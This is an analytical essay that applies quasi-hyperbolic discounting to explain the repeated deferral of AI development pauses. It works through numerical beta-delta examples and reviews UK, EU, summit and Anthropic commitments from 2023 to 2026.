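# Quasi-hyperbolic discounting and the repeated deferral of AI pauses

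## Discounting, present bias and a pause that is always one threshold away

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is an economic model in which people give extra weight to costs and benefits that occur now, compared with all those that occur later. Economists use it to explain why people resolve to start saving next year and then, when next year comes, put it off again. Similarly, a government or an artificial intelligence (AI) company can endorse a slowdown in AI development that should begin when AI reaches a higher level of ability, then postpone it to the next level once AI gets there.

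A capability threshold is the level of AI capability at which a pause or stricter safeguards should begin. A pause here means a halt or marked slowing of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) that lasts until developers meet stated safety conditions.

Some slowdowns do start. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next Claude model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic wanted the extra time for security and alignment work. A model of deferral therefore has to allow for planners who accept a delay when it falls due.

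### What a pause costs and what it buys

The disadvantages of a pause come early. Developers lose revenue, the economy loses some growth, and the politicians who impose the pause use up some of their political influence. A country that slows down may also lose ground to its rivals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, describes the American choice as one between the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of losing the lead over China. Slowing down gives the laboratories time to protect themselves against espionage, and it may prevent accidents and failed training runs of the kind that set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026. Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its advantage comes mainly from having about nine times China's computing power and only secondarily from a research lead of a few months.

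The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that a superintelligent AI might save many of them, so each day of delay could mean more deaths. Even so, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, often finds a short pause worthwhile. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas) and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment, while researchers study the finished system.

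In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Grace (2026) describes often meeting people with a looser version of this view, who want to pause AI at some point, but not yet. They argue that present models are not dangerous and that a late pause would give safety researchers better AI to work with. They also think that the world has limited "pausing credit" and should save it, and that a pause followed by no visible danger would provoke a backlash. Grace replies that nobody can stop development at a precise moment, and that a first pause would build the machinery for a second. She adds that by the time everyone is confident that the models are dangerous, it will be very late to start. One reader was less sure, giving about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

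None of the arguments for waiting requires bias. A planner can have good reasons to prefer a later date and keep preferring it until it arrives. It is puzzling, however, if the planner then prefers a still later date despite having learned nothing new. Economists call this a preference reversal.

### Why exponential discounting never reverses a plan

To discount a future cost or benefit is to count it for less than the same cost or benefit today. The standard method, exponential discounting, multiplies it by a fixed factor δ (delta), no greater than 1, for every period of delay. If u(t) stands for the net benefit t periods from now, the total value of a plan is

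U = u(0) + δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + …

Let one period be the time between one capability threshold and the next. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 10 when it begins and avoids harm of 13 one period later, and that δ is 0.9. When the pause is due to begin, it is worth 0.9 × 13 − 10 = 1.7. One threshold earlier, the loss and the benefit are both one period further away, so both are multiplied by 0.9 and the pause is worth 1.53. Two thresholds earlier, it is worth about 1.38. The value shrinks with distance but stays positive, so a planner who approves of the pause in advance still approves of it when the time comes.

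The economist Robert Strotz proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that, when the weight on an event depends on how far away it is, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that people will keep to their plans. In his example, a constant-rate discounter gives 1957 the same importance relative to 1958 whether the current year is 1956 or 1957. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between the two later years will therefore choose the same division in 1957. With any other pattern of discounting, the relative weights shift as the dates approach, so the best plan can change too.

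Strotz also distinguished the weight people give to a particular date from the weight they give to how far away it is. A person may value champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and that reason is as good in March as it is in August. The weight on a date can upset a plan only if it changes as the date approaches. By the same logic, a government that always regards an election year as a bad time for a pause is consistent, but one that finds next year suitable until next year begins is not. Strotz called the result the "mañana effect", in which people keep putting off until tomorrow the unpleasant things that they do want to do at some point.

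### The beta-delta model

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one more number to the exponential formula. The extra factor β (beta) applies to everything that is not happening now:

U = u(now) + β × [δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + …]

In shorter notation, U = u(now) + β × Σ δᵗu(t), where the sum runs over all future periods. The weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …. When β equals 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the planner has present bias, and most of the discounting can happen at the first step. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, for instance, the weight drops from 1 in the current period to 0.594 in the next, but only to 0.588 in the one after that.

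*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) introduced the formula to study how much a nation saves when each generation cares about its descendants but cares more about itself. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied the same weights to conflicts within one person. By then, psychologists had concluded from experiments on animals and people that discount rates are high over short delays and low over long ones. A generalised hyperbola, which gives an event t periods away a weight of (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), describes this pattern well but is awkward to work with. The beta-delta weights are called "quasi-hyperbolic" because they imitate the hyperbola's main feature while keeping most of the convenience of the exponential formula.

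Laibson wanted to explain why households hold so much of their wealth in forms they cannot easily spend, such as pensions and houses. He argued that people who expect their resolve to fail will value assets that limit what they can do later. Applying the model to governments brings it closer to its original use, in Phelps and Pollak's 1968 work on how much each generation saves for later ones.

### The pause that costs 10 and avoids 13

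As before, the pause has a cost of 10 when it begins and avoids harm of 13 one period later. The planner now has β = 0.7 and δ = 1, which means present bias and no other discounting.

When the pause is one threshold away, its cost and benefit are both in the future, so β applies to both. The pause is worth 0.7 × (13 − 10) = +2.1, so the planner endorses it. When the threshold arrives, the benefit is still in the future and counts as 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, but the cost is immediate and counts in full. The pause is now worth 9.1 − 10 = −0.9, so the planner puts it off.

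The danger and the cost of the pause are both what the planner expected. The pause's value falls by 3 only because the cost, which counted for 7 in advance, counts for 10 on the day. If the same pause is available on the same terms at the next threshold, its value seen from today is again +2.1.

By the same arithmetic, a reversal can happen only when the avoided harm falls between two thresholds. With δ = 1, the planner endorses a future pause if the avoided harm is greater than the cost, here 10, but goes through with it on the day only if the avoided harm reaches 10 ÷ 0.7, or about 14.3. A pause that avoids harm of 20 goes ahead despite the bias, and the planner never endorses one that avoids harm of 8. The range narrows as the cost falls. For a pause that costs 2, it runs from 2 to about 2.9. If Parrack is right that slowing down would cost the United States little, present bias can cause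 a reversal only within a narrow range.

Even a small present bias can reverse a close decision. The online textbook chapter *Time preference* gives an example in which β and δ are both 0.95. Offered $100 next week or $110 the week after, a person values the two at $90.25 and $94.31 and chooses to wait. A week later, the person values the $100, now available immediately, at its full amount and the $110, still a week away, at $99.28, and so takes the $100.

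### Impatience and present bias

Ordinary impatience also makes a planner neglect the future, but its effect differs from that of present bias. A planner with β = 1 and δ = 0.7 discounts heavily but at a constant rate. On the day, this planner values the pause at 0.7 × 13 − 10 = −0.9, as the present-biased planner does. One threshold ahead, the value is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.49 × 13 = −0.63, so the impatient planner rejects the pause at both dates.

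| Planner | Value one threshold ahead | Value on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and consistent (β = 1, δ = 1) | +3 | +3 |
| Impatient and consistent (β = 1, δ = 0.7) | −0.63 | −0.9 |
| Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | +2.1 | −0.9 |

A planner with a low δ consistently neglects later harm, while one with a low β makes plans to pause and then breaks them. An observer who saw only the day of decision could not tell them apart, since both refuse to pause, and by the same margin. They differ in what they wanted beforehand. If a planner never supported a pause, refusing one may simply reflect little concern for later harm. Supporting a pause and then deferring it fits the beta-delta pattern, although new evidence, pressure from competitors or insincerity could lead to the same behaviour.

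Another reason to set δ at or near 1 is that ordinary discounting over short intervals is too weak to make much difference to the example. If thresholds come about six months apart, an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, gives a δ of roughly 0.985 per threshold. A δ of 0.7 would require an annual rate of more than 100 per cent.

Impatience does not always work against a pause either, because the effect of a low δ depends on which costs and benefits come first. In the example, the cost of a pause comes before the benefit, so heavy discounting makes the pause look worse. In Bostrom's basic model, a hasty launch risks the life that people already have, while a delay mainly postpones centuries of extra life, most of it far away. Heavier discounting shrinks that distant gain and favours waiting. The effect reverses again if a successful launch would make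 life much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner.

### What planners believe about themselves

Present-biased planners differ in how well they predict their own future bias. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) sets out the usual definitions, which come mainly from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. A naive planner expects to act without bias in future. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts that its bias will continue. A partly naive planner knows that it will be biased but underestimates how much, so its belief about its future β, written β̂ (beta-hat), lies between the true β and 1.

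Naive, sophisticated and partly naive planners can all have a β of 0.7 and still make different predictions about the next threshold. The naive planner expects to value the pause at 13 − 10 = +3 on the day and to go ahead with it. The sophisticated planner expects to value it at 0.7 × 13 − 10 = −0.9 and to defer. A partly naive planner with β̂ = 0.9 expects a value of 0.9 × 13 − 10 = +1.7, and so expects to pause but will defer when the day comes.

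### Treating a government as a planner

A government, unlike a person, may not have a β at all. Axtell and McRae (2006), in *Changing how we discount to make public policy more responsive*, point out that analyses of laws and regulations conventionally discount costs and benefits exponentially, at a constant rate, even though people do not. If a government reverses its plans for a pause, the discounting rules in its official analyses are therefore unlikely to be the cause. Elections, lobbying and disagreement among officials are more plausible explanations for why it acts as if it were present-biased.

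A model can also replace the single planner with a succession of planners, as economists already do for individuals. Laibson models a consumer as a series of selves, each of which controls one period and takes into account what later selves will do. Strotz compared the situation to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest decides how to share out each year's income, but every year the oldest dies and the next brother takes over, with his own favourites. Successive governments resemble the brothers at least as closely as they resemble one person with weak resolve. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) note that later policies can therefore undo the effects of present ones.

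Whether deferring a pause is a mistake depends on whose judgement counts. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge by the planner's long-run view, with β set to 1, and by that standard deferring a pause worth +3 is a mistake. Strotz was less sure that a person's preferences at any one date deserve such authority, since their preferences at other dates have as good a claim. He suggested trusting people's choices about the future so long as none of the dates involved is close. On that advice, a government's decision about a pause several thresholds away deserves more confidence than its decision on the day.

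Present bias in a government is an assumption that theory does not always support. In a model where a government shares consumption among the generations alive at the time, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) derive a β greater than 1, which they call future bias. Preferences then reverse in the opposite direction. With β = 1.2 and δ = 1, a pause that brings an immediate loss of 10 and avoids a later harm of 9 is worth −1.2 one threshold ahead and +0.8 on the day, so the government would rule out the pause in advance and then carry it out.

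## What was promised for the next threshold, and what happened

Evidence of a preference reversal has to show both what a planner promised beforehand and what it did when the promise fell due. Between 2023 and 2026, governments and AI companies made several promises about AI for some future date, summit or level of capability. The AI company Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, while the other promises concerned laws, shared risk thresholds and product rules. A government would probably need legal powers and an agreed threshold before it could impose a pause, but passing a law late is not the same as refusing to pause.

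### Binding rules in the United Kingdom

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the new government said in that month's King's Speech, the statement of planned laws that opens a session of Parliament, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. The government named no AI bill and set no date or capability threshold, so the only way to check the promise is to look at what each later session produced.

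In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed the bill by at least a year. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted a broader bill that would also cover AI and copyright. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In another exchange that Westminster Brief published, a peer complained that 18 months had passed since the manifesto without a draft bill or even the promised consultation.

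The King's Speech of May 2026 again contained no AI bill. That month an MP asked what the government would do to move beyond voluntary commitments. In an answer reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister pointed to existing rules on the use of AI, new powers over chatbots and the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government body that tests advanced models and relies on the companies for access to them.

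Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, and pressure for a law grew. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for new legislation and a single AI regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, 2026). The next day, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

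Ministers did not rule out every kind of law. In a letter of 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a Commons committee that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions" under consideration. But he told Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). His reasons were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, an AI lawyer, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the material's owners, but no law forbids the training itself.

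On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures he set out for Parliament the same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), were mostly practical. The government would use AI to find security flaws in more of its own software, after two pilots had dealt with 1,352 flaws, and it would plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. It had also kept AISI's pre-release access to new models, after talks with the developers and the US government. Narayan relied for new legal duties on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and covers essential services such as hospitals and water. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he also told AI companies not to release systems whose risks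 they could not adequately control, but this appeal had no legal force.

Soon afterwards the government proposed a clause for the cyber bill that came closer to the manifesto promise. Smith (2026) criticised the clause in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describing it as a broad power to inspect AI companies, test their systems and punish those that refused to cooperate. The power could apply to a developer anywhere in the world if, for instance, a British energy company used its model.

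A month later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They listed ten gaps. The government had not defined which risks were acceptable, had no statutory right to examine models, and had no power to halt a deployment or make companies report incidents. The MPs praised AISI, but pointed out that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a model before release. They recommended targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

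On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He published the letter the next day and told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. He cited an AISI finding that this process had sped up sharply in recent months, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can control it* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Reuters report.

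Burnham's response was mainly international. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency, covering human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. At home he set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the cyber bill, but he announced no AI bill. The G20 summit in Manchester is in November 2027, and *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggested that Burnham's timetable could change considerably before then.

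A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one, and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

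Some evidence supports the worry about access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. But the UK had no frontier AI law, so its figure is of little use for estimating how much worse access would become with one.

By 7 December 2026, nearly two and a half years after the election, the government had not introduced the AI bill, and a senior minister was arguing against having one. The official reasons had changed. In 2025 ministers wanted more time to write a wider bill, but Reynolds now doubted that a national law could work at all.

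### Shared risk thresholds after the Seoul summit

The missing definition of acceptable risk, first on the MPs' list of gaps, was also the subject of an international promise. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement at an AI summit in Seoul, hosted by Britain and South Korea. They aimed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for the next summit, in France. A threshold would mark the point at which a model posed severe risks unless its developer took suitable precautions. The ministers' examples were models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight.

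The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which covered topics such as access, jobs and energy use. The US and the UK did not sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

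The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits of AI and on voluntary cooperation. The US and the UK both signed its declaration, but it again contained no shared thresholds. Neither declaration includes a reason for omitting them. The Seoul signatories had stated an aim without binding themselves to reach it, so the missing thresholds are weaker evidence of a broken promise than the British manifesto is.

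Other work from the same series of summits did arrive on time. Governments at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the work and published the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris meeting.

At Seoul, 16 companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, each defining the risks that the company would consider intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that published a framework by the deadline, but several smaller signatories did not. The companies that published had kept only the easier part of their promise, since publishing a framework demands much less of a company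 than halting when the framework requires it.

### The EU's duties for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and set staggered dates on which its duties were to start. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These rules govern products and do not pause frontier AI development, so a company can satisfy them while it trains ever more capable models.

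In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and many member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to lower costs for European businesses. Under its proposal, the duties would have started once the standards and other support were ready, or on a final deadline if that came first. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

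| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Later start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, are closer to the concerns behind a pause. They require developers of the most powerful models to test for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These rules took effect on time in August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The rules that the EU postponed apply to a much larger group of companies and bear less directly on frontier AI.

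### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is a company, not a government, but its promise comes closest to the pause in the beta-delta model. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models outran its safety procedures. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to apply the safeguards of the next level.

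The first important test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated attackers inside the company. Even so, Anthropic kept its central promise to apply stricter safeguards as capabilities became more dangerous. The safeguards were ready in time, so the company could release the model without a pause.

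On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic removed the general promise to pause. It gave three reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. This made it hard to persuade anyone outside the company that the danger was real.
- Politicians had become more hostile to regulation, and governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
- One company could probably not meet the requirements of the higher safety levels alone. Security against the most capable state attackers, for example, might need help from governments.

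Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that no one would benefit if the company stopped training models while its competitors went ahead.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. According to *Time*, Anthropic still intended to delay development if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It had dropped its broader promise to pause without ever announcing that its safeguards had fallen behind, so nobody can know whether it would have kept it. Later in 2026, Anthropic did accept the delay to its next Claude model that Gangwar reported.

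### The calls of 2026 to slow down

After giving up its promise to pause alone, Anthropic argued for a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for such a slowdown if models began to build their own successors. This trigger was close to the development that Burnham called a tipping point five months later, but preparing for a slowdown is a smaller commitment than agreeing to start one.

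More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a similar request on 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he did not want a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call.

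In September, several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced technology, wanted faster action, and its policy director responded by calling for immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). In November, the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gathered prominent critics who accused the company of racing towards what it had warned about.

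On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the limits would change over time and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Developers have not yet agreed on these limits, so there is no later decision to compare with the promise. Constantin reports that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, made a more immediate demand on the same BBC programme as Reynolds, saying that AI training should pause.

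The US administration rejected the calls for a slowdown. It had never endorsed one, so its refusal was not a reversal. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's later proposal for legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation serve the companies it was supposed to control.

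## How a planner who trusts its future self defers without end

In economics, procrastinating means putting off a task that a person would do sooner if they took the long view. The burden of such a task typically comes immediately and the benefit later, as with an AI pause. A present-biased person may put the task off once. If they are also naive, meaning that they expect to have no bias tomorrow, they may put it off repeatedly.

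The economist George Akerlof did this while living in India for a year. His friend Joseph Stiglitz visited and had to leave behind a box of clothes, which Akerlof promised to post to the United States. He expected the errand to take a full day. Every morning for over eight months, he decided to send the box the next morning. He finally added it to the shipment of another friend who was going home. The New Yorker's *Later* stresses that he sincerely meant to send it.

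Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, argued that each such decision loses little but the losses add up. The blog post *Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025) reproduces his model of the delay in sending Stiglitz a box of clothes. Posting the box costs c, the value of a day's work, and each day of delay deprives Stiglitz of clothes worth x dollars a day to him. Akerlof did not discount the future, but he gave too much weight to the cost of acting today, because today's other work seemed pressing and next week's seemed vague. He therefore kept planning to act tomorrow until c/x days before his departure, when the remaining use of the clothes was no longer worth a day's work. If a day's work is worth $50 and the clothes are worth 50 cents a day, that point comes 100 days before he leaves. In a year-long stay, the 265 days of delay before then cost more than $130, while posting the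 box at the start would have cost $50.

Someone without present bias might also have kept the box, hoping that a traveller would take it. But that person would have planned to wait, whereas Akerlof expected each day to send it the next day and was wrong every time.

### A pause that costs more at each threshold

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, studied tasks that a person must do exactly once. In their main example, someone has four Saturdays in which to write a report and must miss that day's film to do it. The films improve each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of utility. The report brings the same later reward whichever Saturday the person chooses.

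Their numbers can also describe a pause that must happen at one of four capability thresholds and whose cost rises as AI becomes more valuable, although they did not apply them to AI. If the later benefit is the same whenever the pause happens, the planner only needs to compare the costs. An unbiased planner pauses at the first threshold, at a cost of 3. A naive planner with β = 0.5 chooses as follows.

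| Threshold | Cost of pausing now | Cost of pausing at the next threshold, as it seems now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | Defer |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | Defer |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 | Defer |
| 4 | 13 | No later threshold | Pause |

Each time, the planner expects to pause at the next threshold because it assumes its future self will be unbiased and will act before costs rise again. The three deferrals add 2, 3 and 5 to the cost of pausing, though to the planner they appear to save 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The planner eventually pauses at a cost of 13, when it could have paused at a cost of 3. A sophisticated planner with the same β would pause sooner.

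Costs in this example rise by about 60 per cent from one threshold to the next, so only a strongly biased planner would defer. With β = 0.7, the planner would compare a cost of 3 now with a discounted cost of 3.5 at the next threshold and pause at once. When costs rise slowly, even a slightly biased planner can keep deferring. With β = 0.95 and costs that grow by 5 per cent per threshold, a naive planner defers every time, and after 30 thresholds a cost of 3 has become 13. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, however close β is to 1, there are tasks on which a naive person suffers almost the largest loss that the size of the costs and rewards allows.

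### A pause that always costs 10

In the four-threshold example, the planner must act by the last threshold. An AI pause has no such deadline, so suppose instead that the planner can pause at any threshold for a cost of 10, and that each threshold of delay causes expected harm of 3. As in the earlier single-pause example, β is 0.7 and δ is 1.

The naive planner can pause now and lose 10, or defer, suffer harm of 3, and lose 10 by pausing at the next threshold. It multiplies future losses by 0.7, so deferring seems to lose it only 0.7 × (10 + 3) = 9.1, and it defers. At the next threshold it faces the same figures and defers again. After ten deferrals it has suffered harm of 30 to postpone a loss of 10, and it still intends to pause next time.

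The same planner would refuse a delay of two thresholds, because it would see a loss of 0.7 × (10 + 6) = 11.2, compared with 10 from pausing now. It accepts ten thresholds of delay only because it approves them one at a time.

To find when this happens in general, let c be the cost of the pause and h the expected harm from one more threshold of delay. The planner defers if

c > β(c + h).

Dividing both sides by β and then subtracting c gives

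h < c(1 − β)/β.

For c = 10 and β = 0.7, the limit is 4.29. The naive planner defers if one more threshold of delay does less harm than that, and pauses if it does more. The limit rises to 10 when β is 0.5 and falls to 1.11 when β is 0.9. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) derives a version that includes ordinary discounting, with βδ in place of β. Setting δ at 0.985, as in the earlier example of six-month thresholds, raises the limit only from 4.29 to 4.50.

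Because h is the harm from a single step, a planner who can reconsider often is more likely to defer. Suppose delay causes harm of 9 a year. A planner who decides once a year pauses because 9 is above the limit, while one who decides every four months faces harm of 3 each time and keeps deferring. If every new model counts as a threshold, frequent releases make it easier to put off a pause, even if the danger per year stays the same.

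The example also assumes that the whole cost of the pause falls on the day it begins. If only 4 of the 10 falls at once and the rest comes later, pausing now seems to cost 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.2. That is less than the 9.1 that waiting seems to cost, so the planner goes ahead. Only the immediate cost belongs in the condition for deferral, so the limit here falls from 4.29 to 1.71. Present bias therefore better explains the deferral of a pause that halts large projects overnight than the deferral of one whose costs build up over years.

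A planner who has deferred ten times may still expect to act next time. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that people learn from such patterns slowly and often fail to apply what they have learned to the current case. For example, people can know that they usually finish projects late and still be too hopeful about the one they are working on. The planner doesn't have to be fully naive, since for some tasks even a small underestimate of its future bias can be enough to keep it deferring.

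### How small the danger has to look

So far the harm of 3 has been an arbitrary number. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives figures for a rough comparison with the cost of a pause. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which exceeds annual economic output per person of about $85,000. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent.

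Suppose a pause costs the same share of output as the response to Covid-19, or $3,400 per person, all at once. With β = 0.7, a naive planner defers only if one more threshold of delay causes expected harm below about $1,460 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that harm equals a chance of about 1 in 6,900 that the delay kills everyone. The planner would accept larger risks to defer a more expensive pause.

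| Cost of the pause, as a share of one year's US output | Cost per person | Largest added risk per threshold at which the planner defers (β = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $850 | About 1 in 27,000 |
| 4% | $3,400 | About 1 in 6,900 |
| 20% | $17,000 | About 1 in 1,400 |
| 100% | $85,000 | About 1 in 270 |

Many AI researchers believe the risk is higher than this. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If a 5 per cent risk were spread evenly over twenty thresholds, each would add 1 in 400. That is about 17 times the limit for the pause that costs 4 per cent of output, and it would still be too high if pausing removed only a tenth of the risk. These figures also leave out the loss of future generations, which would make h even larger.

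A stronger bias does little to close the gap. To defer a $3,400 pause when one more threshold adds a 1 per cent risk, the planner would need a β of about 0.03, which means counting a dollar of later harm as three cents.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a much higher risk estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI at 75 per cent over 18 months of full-speed development. In one of Gan's scenarios, a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes development. This lowers the risk to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is more productive, a plan of this type can reduce that loss to as little as 4.1 per cent. Gan does not convert risk and services into a common unit, but a planner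 with a β of 0.7 who accepted these numbers and valued lives as US agencies do would not defer.

The condition should count only the harm that pausing would prevent, which may be smaller than the total risk from AI. Gan distinguishes the danger of training stronger models, which stops during a pause, from the danger of models already in use, which continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that halting technological progress still carries some risk once any risky technology exists. They find that some growth usually minimises the total risk, because further progress can bring protective technology and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. However, their result concerns technology in general, and a halt to frontier AI would let other research continue.

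A pause may also do more harm than the lost output suggests. In an earlier paper (2024), Jones asked what risk of extinction would be worth accepting if AI raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an essay that extends his model, finds a weaker case for accepting high risk if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. A planner persuaded by Jones's argument may well oppose a pause, but will usually oppose it in advance too, and so will not have promised one.

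Present bias can therefore explain deferral only while one more step seems to add little expected harm. A planner who keeps putting off a manageable pause must think the added risk is tiny, care little about the loss, or have another reason. Anthropic, for example, gave several other reasons when it dropped its promise to pause.

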